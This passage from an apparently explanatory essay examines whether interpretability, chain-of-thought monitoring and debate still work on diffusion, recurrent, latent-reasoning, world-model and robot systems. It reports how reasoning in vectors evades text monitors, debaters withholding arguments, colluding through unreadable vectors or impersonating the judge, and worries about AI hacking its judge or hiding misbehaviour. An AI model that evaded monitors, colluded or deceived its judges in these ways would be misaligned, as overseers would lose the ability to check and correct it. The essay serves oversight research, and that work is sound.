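| 1 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
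| 10 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 27 | −0.02 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Dream was easier to steer at every layer but one, and its advantage was by far the largest at the last layer tested. The researchers intervened at each of 30 passes, which gave them many more chances to push the text in the right direction, so the result doesn't show that Dream's features were better. Still, it shows that a new architecture can make an interpretability method more useful as well as less useful.

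Another borrowed method, causal tracing, damages a model's input and then restores one activation at a time to see which ones bring back the right answer. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used it to study how LLaDA recalls facts, then repeated the analysis on Dream, which had different training data. The main pattern was the same in both, including a strong role for attention to the subject of the question in the first six layers. Findings can therefore carry over between at least these two diffusion models. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) describes mechanistic research on such models as "still emerging".

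### Where agreement between models may end

Most of these successes involve how models represent text they are given. Findings about how models reason may transfer less well. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, May 2026) compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems. Its measure of similarity runs from 0 to 1 and is high when two models represent the same problems as similar to each other. The paper divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. The paper concludes that findings about how models process input, such as induction heads, should generalise across architectures, but findings about reasoning circuits in late layers probably won't.

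This fits the Mamba results, where simple features matched best. But the study tested only transformers, so it can't show what a different architecture would do. Models with random weights were also more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), which suggests that much of the similarity comes from the shared design. A network with a different design might match less closely even in its early layers. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because Usama and Chang report a similarity of 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

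Circuits can also become harder to trace even if the model is still a transformer. Many current models use a mixture of experts, in which a small component called a router sends each activation to a few of many sub-networks. Barez and colleagues explain that this complicates patching, because replacing an activation in one layer may lead routers in later layers to choose different experts. If the output changes, researchers can't easily tell whether the activation itself mattered or whether the change came from running different experts.

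The number of possible routes also grows very quickly. A router that picks 2 experts out of 8 has 28 possible choices in each layer, while one that picks 8 out of 256 has about 410 trillion. Probes largely avoid this problem because they only read activations. But expert routing has already caused circuit research some of the trouble that people expect from the transformer's successor, even though it would not affect Frankle and Rush's bet on the transformer.

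### Doubts about sparse autoencoders on transformers

A method that carries over to a new architecture can be no more useful there than it was before, and it is unclear how well sparse autoencoders work even on ordinary transformers. Korznikov and colleagues trained some autoencoders normally and restricted others so that many of their parameters stayed random. In the best-performing restricted version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point. These autoencoders scored almost as well as normal ones on how easily a language model could describe their features (0.87 against 0.90) and on how well single features picked out a concept (0.69 against 0.72). They did as well at changing one fact without disturbing others (0.73 against 0.72).

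"Close" allowed a deviation of up to 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning. With the directions fixed completely, the score for changing facts fell to around 0.6. The researchers also tested autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, three of the four designs found only 7–9% of the features, while Top-K found 43%. All four explained about 71% of the variation in the data, so a good reconstruction didn't show that an autoencoder had found the right features.

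Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the usual evaluations, not as a verdict against sparse autoencoders. The criticism still weakens the evidence from diffusion models, because *DLM-Scope* relied partly on reconstruction quality and automated descriptions of features. Good scores on Dream show that the method works about as well there as on a transformer, but it may not work very well on either. The criticism doesn't affect the probing results on Mamba, because those probes didn't use sparse autoencoders.

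### Debate on the same models

A recurrent or diffusion chatbot could take part in a debate without any change to the protocol. Hybrid models, which use ordinary attention in only some layers, may already have done so. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, one of the pairs that gained from a critic consisted of Qwen3.5 models with 122 and 35 billion parameters, which are hybrids if they share the design of the smaller ones that Young studied.

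This comparison favours protocols. Within one model family, debate ran at 122 billion parameters, while the interpretability tool built for the recurrent state failed at 4 billion. But the two projects had very different goals, and the debate experiment only had to show that a critic helped a judge. None of the debate experiments described earlier was designed to compare architectures, so they can't separate the effect of a recurrent state from the effects of other differences between models.

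Protocols can also be used sooner after a change of architecture. Mamba had been public for four months before Paulo and colleagues tested their interpretability tools on it, and for ten before Wang, Ge and colleagues compared its features with a transformer's. A company that changed architecture could run debates on the day it finished training a model. Interpretability researchers might need months to adapt their tools and check that they worked, and the company would have to hold the model back or use it without those tools in the meantime.

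Training debaters would take more adaptation than running them, at least with diffusion models. Common training methods raise the probability of statements that won debates. For a left-to-right model, the probability of a statement is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. A diffusion model could have filled in the same statement in many orders (3,628,800 for a ten-token statement filled in one token at a time), so developers have to estimate the probability instead of calculating it exactly. This is an engineering problem similar in kind to those that *DLM-Scope* solved for sparse autoencoders.

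A diffusion model may also settle on a conclusion before it fills in the steps that appear to lead to it. A judge who reads those steps in order could misunderstand how the model reached its answer.

### Quoting a long transcript

In a long debate, a model with a fixed-size state might forget what its opponent said, because it has to compress the whole transcript into a memory that doesn't grow.

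Arora and colleagues tested this kind of recall in small models trained from scratch. Each model read 32 pairs of arbitrary symbols and then had to name the partner of one symbol. Transformers above a minimal size answered correctly essentially every time. The best Mamba model was right 91% of the time, and a recurrent design called H3 was almost never right.

A debater who recalled each earlier statement with 91% accuracy would get ten of them all right only about 40% of the time, if the errors were independent. But the disadvantage depended on the task. Mamba matched or beat every other architecture at every size in the second task, where related symbols could be far apart but followed a grammar that made some pairings more likely than others. Natural language is also more predictable than random pairs of symbols, so 91% may be too pessimistic for real debates.

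Forgetting could affect who wins a debate. In OpenAI's debates between people, dishonest debaters could keep shifting the meaning of a vague phrase. An honest debater has to remember the original wording to expose this. A dishonest debater can get away with changing its story if its opponent has a poor memory, but is more likely to contradict itself by accident if its own memory is poor. When both debaters are copies of the same forgetful model, it is unclear from theory which of them would suffer more.

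Developers could do a lot to catch or prevent misquotations without looking inside the model. A simple program can check whether a quotation appears in the transcript. Debate also narrows to one claim at a time, so developers could show both debaters the relevant passage again at every turn. Or they could use a hybrid model, whose attention layers keep a record of the earlier text. It is hard to judge from Arora and colleagues' results whether any of these measures would be necessary. A full-sized model would have a much larger state than theirs, and the experiment doesn't show how long a transcript would have to be before such a model began to misquote it.

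## Models whose reasoning does not appear as text

Recurrent and diffusion models can still write out their reasoning before they answer. A model that uses latent reasoning also answers in words, but it reasons in vectors.

### Why transformers think out loud, and two ways to stop

When a transformer computes its next token, information moves only from the first layer to the last. The last layer's results can return to the first layer only if the model writes a token and reads it on the next pass. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains that any long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text. Suppose a problem takes 100,000 steps, each depending on the one before, and one layer can do one step. A network with 100 layers then needs about 1,000 passes and writes a token after each. People can usually follow these tokens because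 the model learned to write from human text.

An ordinary language model turns the last layer's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token and feeds it back into the first layer. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) presents Coconut, a latent reasoning model that skips the token and feeds the vector itself back in. A marker after the question switches Coconut into this mode, and another switches it back to words for the answer.

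To build Coconut, the researchers first trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on written solutions. They then replaced the first written step with vectors, then the first two, and so on until none remained. They penalised errors only in the remaining text, so the vectors didn't have to encode the deleted words. On school arithmetic, GPT-2 scored 42.9% with written reasoning, 34.1% with Coconut's vectors and 16.5% with neither. Without the gradual replacement, Coconut scored only 14.4%.

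Coconut scored 97.0% on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about which category something belongs to, while written reasoning scored 77.5%. Hao and colleagues thought this was because a vector can carry several possibilities at once, while a written word commits the model to one. In one puzzle, the most probable category after the first vector had a probability of only 0.33, and after the second vector, a descendant of a different category had a probability of 0.87. They interpreted this as a search along several paths in parallel.

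Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, used recurrent depth instead, which repeats some of the layers before the model writes each token. Two layers first turn the text into vectors, e. A block of four layers then updates a state, which starts out random:

new state = R(e, old state)

The four layers, R, receive e again on every loop, which helps keep the process stable. Two final layers turn the last state into a prediction. With 32 loops, a model with eight layers is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers deep. The researchers trained a 3.5-billion-parameter version with a random number of loops. They used ordinary text, so the model needed no worked solutions. A looped model can still write a chain of thought, but it has less need to.

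### Whether leading models already do this

On 1 September 2026 *The Information* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, says the source was an anonymous person with knowledge of Astra's development. ("Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in vectors.) Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, said that if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but didn't deny the recurrence. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki had asked developers to report such changes in a 2025 paper he wrote with Korbak and others.

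If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is very different from Coconut. In the example above, doubling the network to 200 layers would cut the number of passes from 1,000 to 500, which would still leave plenty of text to read. The doubling matters more for short plans, because a plan of 150 steps would fit into a single pass of the deeper network and the model could complete it without writing anything down.

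OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devotes nearly 30 pages to monitorability, roughly how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing, for example from its chain of thought. The card acknowledges that monitorability declined, according to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese translation of an article by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka. Raschka sees no evidence that looping caused the decline, and thinks Astra writes less because stronger models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. That is plausible, but shorter reasoning gives a monitor less to read whatever the cause.

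In November, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that some changes of architecture improve a model's reasoning without written thoughts, as does lower perplexity in the base model (the model before any further training). They expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects more evidence for the link with perplexity. Developers pretrain models to lower perplexity, so written reasoning could become less informative even if they never change the architecture.

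Smaller developers are more openly committed to latent reasoning. ByteDance's Ouro and the open model Nanbeige4.2-3B are looped transformers. Pathway's researchers say their vector-based model costs up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model, as Live Science reported in *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning*. They tested it on ARC-AGI, a set of nonverbal shape puzzles, and success on these puzzles is weak evidence that such a model could do the work of a leading language model. As of December 2026, public evidence does not show that any leading model reasons entirely in vectors, though at least one may do somewhat more of its reasoning in vectors than its predecessors did.

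### Monitoring loses its input, but debate does not

Latent reasoning would affect some oversight protocols far more than others. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, depends on the reasoning being readable as text. An automated monitor, often a weaker model, reads an AI's reasoning and flags anything suspicious so that developers can block or review the action. This has worked well because misbehaving models often write out their plans, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

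Korbak and colleagues call this opportunity fragile. The threats they list include new architectures that reason in vectors, training that rewards reasoning for looking good, and heavy reinforcement learning, which may cause the text to drift away from ordinary English. Irving, Shah and Shlegeris, who all helped to develop or promote oversight protocols, co-wrote the paper, so the warning comes partly from people who favour this kind of research.

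Developers may be able to slow the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training a model for monitorability improved it across several settings. The paper leaves open whether the gains would survive further training or deliberate evasion. It describes missing information as the most serious way for monitoring to fail, because a monitor can't use reasoning that the text leaves out. A model that works entirely in vectors could still write an explanation for the monitor, but it wouldn't have needed that explanation to reach its answer.

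Debate doesn't have this problem, because its judge rules on finished statements, as the human judges did in Carro and colleagues' experiment.

The theorem for doubly-efficient debate is harder to satisfy, because it requires the honest debater to write out its reasoning in steps that a person could check. Coconut is weak evidence that a model that reasons in vectors could do this. Hao and colleagues could end its vector mode early and have it write out the remaining steps, but the puzzles had at most six steps, and the model had first learned from written solutions.

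Developers who train debaters would also lose a useful check on whether a debater is withholding a strong counterargument so that training never reinforces it. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out, but a debater that reasons in text might at least write down why it is holding back.

### Letting one debater read the other's thoughts

Irving suggested letting Bob see Alice's thoughts or context to keep the debaters equally informed. Suppose Alice deliberately plants the fault in clause 700 of the contract. If she reasons in text, she may note that the clause contradicts a schedule the judge won't read, which would let Bob go straight to that clause.

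If Alice reasons in vectors, Bob can still see her context, including the client's instructions and every document she read. A copy of Alice with the same documents might be able to work out everything she did. But Bob would have to search 1,024 clauses for a fault Alice already knows about.

Bob might also be able to read the vectors directly. In Coconut, a thought has the same form as an input, so an exact copy of the model could read it without translation. Hao and colleagues cite earlier work in which several models communicated through vectors instead of words. Direct reading should work as long as both debaters have the same weights, as they did when Kenton and colleagues trained one model to play both parts. If developers trained Alice and Bob separately, her vectors might mean something different to him. An ordinary transformer debating a new latent reasoner probably couldn't interpret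 its vectors.

The judge and the developers couldn't read the vectors Alice passed to Bob either. Two debaters rewarded for beating each other have little reason to collude, but a developer who wanted to check that they weren't colluding would have to interpret those vectors.

### What researchers have recovered from latent reasoning

Early evidence suggests that some latent reasoning is surprisingly easy to read. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, studied Coconut and CODI. CODI learns latent reasoning partly by imitating a model that writes its steps. They trained a version of each from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and from a Llama model (about a billion parameters). Each model had six vectors to reason with.

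To check whether the vectors mattered, the researchers first removed the latent reasoning. The models still almost always gave the same answers on ProsQA and another set of logic puzzles. The researchers also trained models to answer both with and without the vectors, and the two modes scored within 0.4 percentage points of each other on the puzzles. Coconut's success on ProsQA therefore probably came from training on worked solutions and didn't require the parallel search that Hao and colleagues had described.

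On arithmetic, the original models did need at least some of their vectors. Dilgren and Wiegreffe read a vector by comparing it with the model's output direction for each token and keeping the ten closest tokens. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and the model has to work out the total time for 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. Three of Coconut's vectors were closest to the tokens 30, 40 and 70, which are, in order, the minutes for the crosswords, for the sudokus and for both together.

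A program then searched the decoded tokens for a complete solution, and could also use numbers from the question. The ranges cover the four models.

| What the program looked for | How often it found it |
|---|---|
| A correct solution, when the model's answer was right | 65–93% |
| A correct solution, when the model's answer was wrong | 24–36% |
| Any of five solutions to unrelated problems | 2–8% |

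The last row shows that the program wasn't finding solutions simply because it had so many tokens to choose from. Three of the four models mostly stored intermediate results. When the program couldn't take other numbers from the question, it found a correct solution for only 8–17% of their right answers.

Overseers usually won't have a correct solution to look for. For such cases, Dilgren and Wiegreffe guessed which calculation had produced each decoded number, then tested each guess with three edits to the question. If 30 stands for 10 × 3, changing 3 crosswords to 6 should change the decoded number to 60. For the smaller Coconut model, the method recovered a full solution for 93% of right answers when at least one of the three edits per step had to produce the predicted number, and 67% when all three did. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers, so failing to recover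 a solution suggests the answer may be wrong.

The method worked about as well on the larger version of CODI as on the smaller one, but its success rate fell by up to 49 percentage points on the larger version of Coconut. The larger Coconut had also learned arithmetic badly, scoring 35.7% against 59.4% with written reasoning, so its size may not explain the drop.

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) used probing instead, and found that a linear function of the latent vectors could recover the internal states of an equivalent model that wrote out its steps. The paper calls the vectors "faithful, compressed encodings of the reasoning process". Probing alone doesn't establish that, because it can't show that the model uses the information. Dilgren and Wiegreffe more cautiously say that their evidence doesn't show the decoded solutions caused the answers. A stronger test would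 change the vectors, for example by replacing the one for 30 with one for 60 and checking whether Carmen's total rises from 70 to 100.

The most serious limitation is that Coconut and CODI learned from written steps, so it isn't surprising that their vectors resemble text. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the usual tools may fail on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining, as Geiping and colleagues' model did. When that model works on numerical problems, some of its vectors move in orbits, which a list of the nearest words would do little to explain. If future models learn latent reasoning without worked solutions, the 65–93% range may be much too optimistic.

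### Turning activations into English

Newer tools describe an activation in sentences instead of listing nearby tokens. Barez and colleagues' survey covers two of them. Patchscopes inserts an activation from one run of a model into a different prompt, such as a request to explain a word, and the model's continuation serves as the explanation. LatentQA fine-tunes a language model to answer questions about activations. An activation oracle works the same way, but is trained on a wide range of questions so that people can ask it about things it wasn't specifically trained to detect.

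A natural language autoencoder has the same aim as a sparse autoencoder but rewrites the activation as text instead of a list of features. One model describes an activation x in words, and another uses only the description to produce a copy, x̂. Training rewards both models for making the error ‖x − x̂‖² small, which encourages detailed descriptions. The descriptions may still be misleading, because the two models could develop a private code in which a remark about the weather stands for a number. An oracle can go wrong by basing a plausible answer on the question instead of the activation.

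All these tools need a pretrained language model to produce their descriptions. Even Dilgren and Wiegreffe's simpler method works only because the model has tokens such as 30 in its vocabulary. The case for interpretability being independent of architecture was that every network has activations. This still holds for probes, but the tools best suited to reading unfamiliar reasoning now depend on language, as critics say protocols do.

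This dependence isn't much of a problem for a model that reasons in vectors but still answers in words, because developers can fine-tune a copy of it to describe those vectors. But if the model has learned to deceive its overseers, the copy may have too. An older model might be a more trustworthy translator, but it would first have to learn what the new model's vectors mean.

### Checking a translation

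If reasoning moves from text into vectors, chain-of-thought monitoring would be weakened the most and debate over finished arguments the least. Some interpretability methods still work on such reasoning, though the evidence comes from very small models. Interpretability would also become more important, since without a chain of thought there would be no other way to observe the reasoning directly. Korbak and colleagues think it still needs breakthroughs before people can rely on it to oversee AI agents.

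Monitoring might still work if another model translates the AI's reasoning into text that a monitor can read. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests that developers may have to train such a model. A translator could also help debate by giving Bob a readable version of Alice's thoughts, even if the two have different architectures.

But somebody has to check the translation, and people couldn't read millions of translated sentences. Debate might help. Bob could point to one sentence, such as "the judge won't read the schedule", and claim that it shows Alice hiding a fault. If Alice said it was a mistranslation, the judge could ask for a test like the one with the crosswords. The developers could delete the schedule from the contract, run Alice again and see whether the sentence disappears. This is speculative, and such tests are much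 easier to design for arithmetic, where anyone can calculate that 30 should become 60. Even if the sentence did disappear, that might only mean Alice had stopped thinking about the schedule.

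## Systems that learn from video, action or reward instead of text

Unlike a latent reasoner, which still answers in words, a system that learned only from video, its own actions or rewards might have no language. Nobody could then simply prompt it to argue one side of a debate, but interpretability researchers could still examine its activations.

### What these systems take in and put out

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks language models are useful but won't lead to real intelligence. His new company, AMI, builds world models instead and raised a reported $1 billion in its first funding round (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). The term "world model" covers many different designs. LeCun defines it as something that lets an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions" (quoted in ABC News, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs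 building 'physical AI'*).

LeCun's preferred design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) uses one to plan for a robot. An encoder, E, turns an observation of the scene and the robot's own position into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A predictor, P, takes that embedding and a possible action and predicts the next embedding. Training minimises

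L = ‖P(E(o), g(a)) − E(o′)‖² + λR(E)

Here o is the observation, a is the action, g turns the action into numbers, and o′ is what the robot observed next. The first term is the squared error of the prediction. R penalises an encoder that turns every scene into (0, 0), which would reduce that error to zero but make the predictions useless.

To choose its actions, the system feeds each prediction back into P, which lets it predict the result of several actions in a row. It then compares the last predicted embedding with the embedding of a goal, such as a picture of a box on a shelf. If the goal is (3, 1), a plan that ends at (2.8, 1.1) has a squared distance of 0.05 and one that ends at (1, 0) has a squared distance of 5, so the system picks the first plan. The system never rebuilds the picture, and its encoder keeps only what affects the next state.

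That seems to help with planning. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, cites a probing study in which a video model's representations were useful for action because it was trained to predict rather than to reconstruct its input. But the tasks are still modest. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which introduced the version used in the robot planner, tested it on navigation, motion planning and moving objects.

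A reinforcement-learning agent can also plan with a learned model. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, learned Go, chess, shogi and a set of video games without being told the rules. It encodes the board or screen, predicts the next encoding and the reward for each move it considers, and estimates how well the game will go from there. It then searches through these predictions to choose a move. MuZero differs from the robot planner mainly in that its goal is set by its reward, so people can't give it a new goal as a picture.

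Vision-language-action models are an intermediate case. They take in camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the soup in the basket", and produce motor commands. Developers usually build them from a pretrained model that handles both images and text, so they have learned from a great deal of language even though their output is movement.

### A debate about crates

Debate needs a claim, a counter-claim, evidence that the judge can inspect and a reward for winning. Developers can reward any agent for winning, but the other three are harder to provide. The game of Go has them only because its rules determine who won.

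Suppose a warehouse uses a joint-embedding model to plan how to clear an aisle in 1,024 small movements. Choosing a plan amounts to a claim that it will clear the aisle. A second copy of the model could dispute this by proposing another plan or picking out a movement that would go wrong. The warehouse manager, who is the judge, can't inspect the evidence, because each prediction is a list of numbers. Neither copy can raise a problem unrelated to the goal picture, such as the crates blocking a fire exit.

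One repair is to use pictures as evidence. If the world model generated video, Bob could point to a blocked exit or the moment when a stack of crates tips over, and the manager would need to watch only a few seconds. This suits LeCun's design least. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) points out that models which reconstruct pixels offer a visual check on what they have learned, while a JEPA learns and predicts entirely in embeddings. Somebody could train a decoder to turn the embeddings into pictures, but the encoder may have discarded whatever didn't affect the next state. The label on a crate doesn't affect how the crate falls, so the decoder might have to invent it.

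A predicted video can show something that would never happen, unlike a pixel in the 2018 digit game, which always came from the real image. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that how realistic a video looks is only weakly correlated with whether its physics is correct. A debater rewarded for convincing the manager would therefore have an incentive to learn to make videos look realistic, even when the physics is wrong.

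The manager could settle some disputes by experiment instead. Alice states what she predicts halfway through the plan, Bob says which half contains the mistake, and they keep halving, as with the contract, until one movement is left. The robot then makes that movement, and a program compares what the camera sees with Alice's prediction, as in training. This speculative design needs no language and resembles doubly-efficient debate. However, someone has to recreate the situation just before the disputed movement, and some movements are too dangerous to test, such as one that might drop a crate on a worker. The design also fails if every prediction is slightly off, because 1,024 small errors could leave a crate in the doorway without any single movement looking wrong. And no picture or experiment could settle many important questions, such as whether a contract is fair.

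### A language model that speaks for the agent

The other repair is to attach a language model that describes the agent's plans and debates on its behalf. This works only if the language model describes the agent truthfully. Rewarding it for winning debates would train it to describe the agent convincingly, whether or not the description is accurate.

Experiments on robots show that a model's actions can contradict its instructions. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) told a vision-language-action model called π0.5 not to do its task. It did the task anyway in 96.7% of 30 trials, compared with 86.7% in the baseline. Information about the instruction was still present inside the models, since a probe on the late layers of every language-capable model they tested could identify the type of prompt with over 99% accuracy. The models mostly used the instruction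 only when the scene left the task unclear.

A spokesman that read those layers could correctly report that the robot had been told to leave the soup alone, and the judge might conclude that the robot would obey. Grant and colleagues didn't ask the robots to explain themselves, so this example only illustrates the risk. Developers could catch this particular error by watching the robot, but to check the spokesman's account of the robot's reasons they would have to look inside it, perhaps with the activation-to-text translators that researchers are developing for language models.

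The spokesman would also separate two abilities that the debate theorems require of a single debater. The language model can predict human judgements, but the agent has the knowledge about crates. If Bob's planner detects a flaw that his spokesman can't put into words, Bob loses a debate he should have won.

### Byrnes's case against overseeing AI with AI

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, expects the AI that matters most to learn roughly the way a brain does. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) describes this "brain-like" AI as a kind of reinforcement learner, not yet invented, that plans with a learned model and has more in common with MuZero than with language models. Such an AI could learn language much as people do, so it might argue well in English, but Byrnes doubts its motives.

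Byrnes's rough guess is that about 99% of a language model's competent behaviour comes from imitating human text, and he thinks today's models seem fairly nice because that text is fairly nice. A brain-like AI would instead get its behaviour from rewards. Training it to behave well in front of people would reward it as much for not getting caught as for not doing anything wrong.

He gives three reasons for doubting that AI can help oversee AI of this kind. Language models are trustworthy enough but not competent enough to make a huge difference, and he doesn't know how to make even a weak brain-like AI trustworthy. An overseer would also have to learn the stronger AI's new concepts to follow what it was doing, and might change its own motives in the process. Finally, an AI that has spent six months building a start-up bases each decision on everything it has learned there, so an overseer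 can't judge one decision without more or less redoing the project.

Byrnes doesn't mention debate in this argument, which only partly applies to it. Both debaters can be untrustworthy, because the protocol relies on their rivalry, and the judge can be a person. If Bob is an exact copy of Alice, he has the same six months of experience, but the judge doesn't. Alice and Bob would have to turn what they learned into claims the judge can check, and much of it may be a feel for customers that neither could break into steps. Lechner and colleagues pointed out this weakness with learned facts.

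In an earlier online discussion, Byrnes objected to debate itself. He argued that an AI that really plans how to win would probably think of breaking out of its computer and hacking the judge, and that an AI that doesn't plan wouldn't be capable enough to matter. Rohin Shah, the lead author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, replied that people are very capable without pursuing their aims so ruthlessly, and that an AI might improve by searching better among ordinary moves instead of considering wilder ones. Byrnes conceded that he had left out an AI that tries to win within the spirit of the rules, but still thought that plain debate training would more likely than not produce destructive aims. Shah's own estimate for a similar scenario was perhaps 30%, so they disagreed less than it first appeared. In the August 2026 training experiment, Alice wrote comments impersonating the judge, which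 fits Byrnes's worry on a small scale, although she learned to do this when she had no opponent.

Ryan Greenblatt gave a broader reply in the comments under Byrnes's post. He expects training from human feedback, interpretability and control (methods for limiting the harm that a misaligned AI can do) to transfer to MuZero-like systems. He didn't argue for this in detail, and Byrnes would dispute it. Greenblatt also thinks a system like that would probably include language models as components. If so, a debate in English would remain possible, but the language model's arguments might not represent the whole system.

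Byrnes works on reward functions and hopes to learn from neuroscience how people come to care about each other, so none of this means he favors interpretability.

### Probes on models of moving objects

Joseph and colleagues trained probes on every layer of V-JEPA 2, a video model built to LeCun's design, and of VideoMAE-v2, which learns by reconstructing missing pixels. Neither probe training nor the models' predictions required captions. The probes' labels came from pairs of short films that are identical up to one frame, after which one breaks the laws of physics, for example when an object vanishes or a cube turns into a cone.

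In V-JEPA 2's early layers, the probes did little better than chance at identifying the impossible film. About a third of the way through the model, their accuracy jumped to roughly 85–95%, then declined again towards the output. The jump came at the same relative depth in three sizes of the model. Weakening certain attention heads at that depth substantially reduced the model's performance on physics tasks but hardly changed its ability to classify still photographs, so these heads seem to matter to the model's handling of physics.

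In a second set of films, a simulated ball rolled at a known speed and in a known direction. Probes could read the speed from the earliest layers, but the direction only after the jump. Changing the ball's direction of motion inside the model required adjusting dozens of dimensions together. Steering vectors and sparse autoencoders work with one direction in activation space at a time, so they may split a concept like this into pieces. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) uses features with several dimensions to steer robots. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) builds on the physics probes by intervening on a video encoder while it runs.

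### Injecting one task into another

Grant and colleagues ran the largest set of experiments on robots, with more than 420,000 trials, mostly in simulation, on five vision-language-action models. In their main test, they recorded a model's activations during task A, then inserted them into the same model while it was processing a different scene and instructions for task B. One of the models, π0.5, repeated its movements from task A in 99.6% of 1,968 trials. For example, it reached for where a cup had been in task A, whereas a robot that represented the task as "pick up the cup" should look for a cup in the new scene.

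In a test with a real robot arm, the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been during recording. With the injected activations, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials and closed on empty air, or on the wrong block if one was there. Without them, it went to the object. This suggests that the models learn locations more than objects, which would explain why other researchers had already seen these robots fail when somebody moved an object slightly. The hardware test covered only one model and one pair of tasks.

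The same study trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders and put their rebuilt activations back into the robots. A model like π0.5 processes 50 action tokens at a time, and the autoencoder can treat each token separately or work on their average.

| Robot model | Movements followed the injected task | Task success, tokens kept separate | Task success, tokens averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 81% | 3% |
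| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 80% | 7% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 51% | 80% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 80% | 83% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 67% | 66% |

The first column leaves out steps where the movement was about equally close to both tasks. Those steps made up 0.3% of the total for π0.5 but 60% for X-VLA, so X-VLA's figure means much less.

Averaging improved X-VLA but ruined π0.5, where it erased the difference between approaching an object, gripping it and finishing, even though the averaged version still explained more than 95% of the variation. With OpenVLA-OFT, writing the result back into the model in a different way removed the damage. An older version of OpenVLA, which picks its movements from a fixed list, failed every time the researchers inserted an autoencoder anywhere but the last layer, because small errors turned into wrong movements. A method tuned on one of these models could easily have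 given useless results on another.

All five were also transformers. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) set out to review language, vision and robot models in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, but excluded neural networks unrelated to the transformer. V-JEPA 2 is a transformer as well. These studies therefore test what happens when the data and the training goal change but the architecture stays mostly the same.

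The evidence is thinnest for models that don't use language. Grant and colleagues included one such robot model, ACT, as a control. Injecting activations into it changed nothing, but they tried only ten times.

### Naming a feature without words

Researchers named InceptionV1's curve detectors by looking at the images that activated them, so people can name features without captions. The same approach should work on video for features that represent something visible. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations* (2026) reports interpretable features for changes of state in first-person video.

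Features in robot models can also be named by what the robot is doing when they are active. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) ties features to events in a robot's behaviour. According to a summary by Grant and colleagues, OpenVLA and π0.5 succeeded less often when those features were suppressed. Grant and colleagues' own method compared tasks that involve a concept with tasks that don't, and found 79 named concepts, all to do with motion, objects and space. Removing a single feature often made no difference, probably because the models store the same concept in several places.

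Games are easier still, because a program can label the positions. DeepMind researchers trained probes on AlphaZero using an ordinary chess engine's labels for concepts such as material and king safety, and found many of these human concepts in the network. Researchers at DeepMind later looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero that people lack. They couldn't name these concepts, so they showed four grandmasters example positions. All four then did better on further positions of the same kind, which suggests that people can learn some unfamiliar concepts without having words for them.

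That worked because chess has right answers to check against. The concepts that matter most for safety can't be recognized by sight or checked against a score. A researcher who wants a probe for lying in a language model can write a thousand true and false sentences in an afternoon. For a system that has never used language, the researcher would need reliably labeled recordings of it deceiving someone, and recordings of a system that deceived well would be the hardest to label.

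### Findings about a system that keeps learning

Joseph and colleagues studied frozen models, whose weights no longer change. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to keep changing its weights as it works (continual learning). He writes that an AI with good intentions today "becomes a different AGI as you run it". A map of its features made today would also go out of date.

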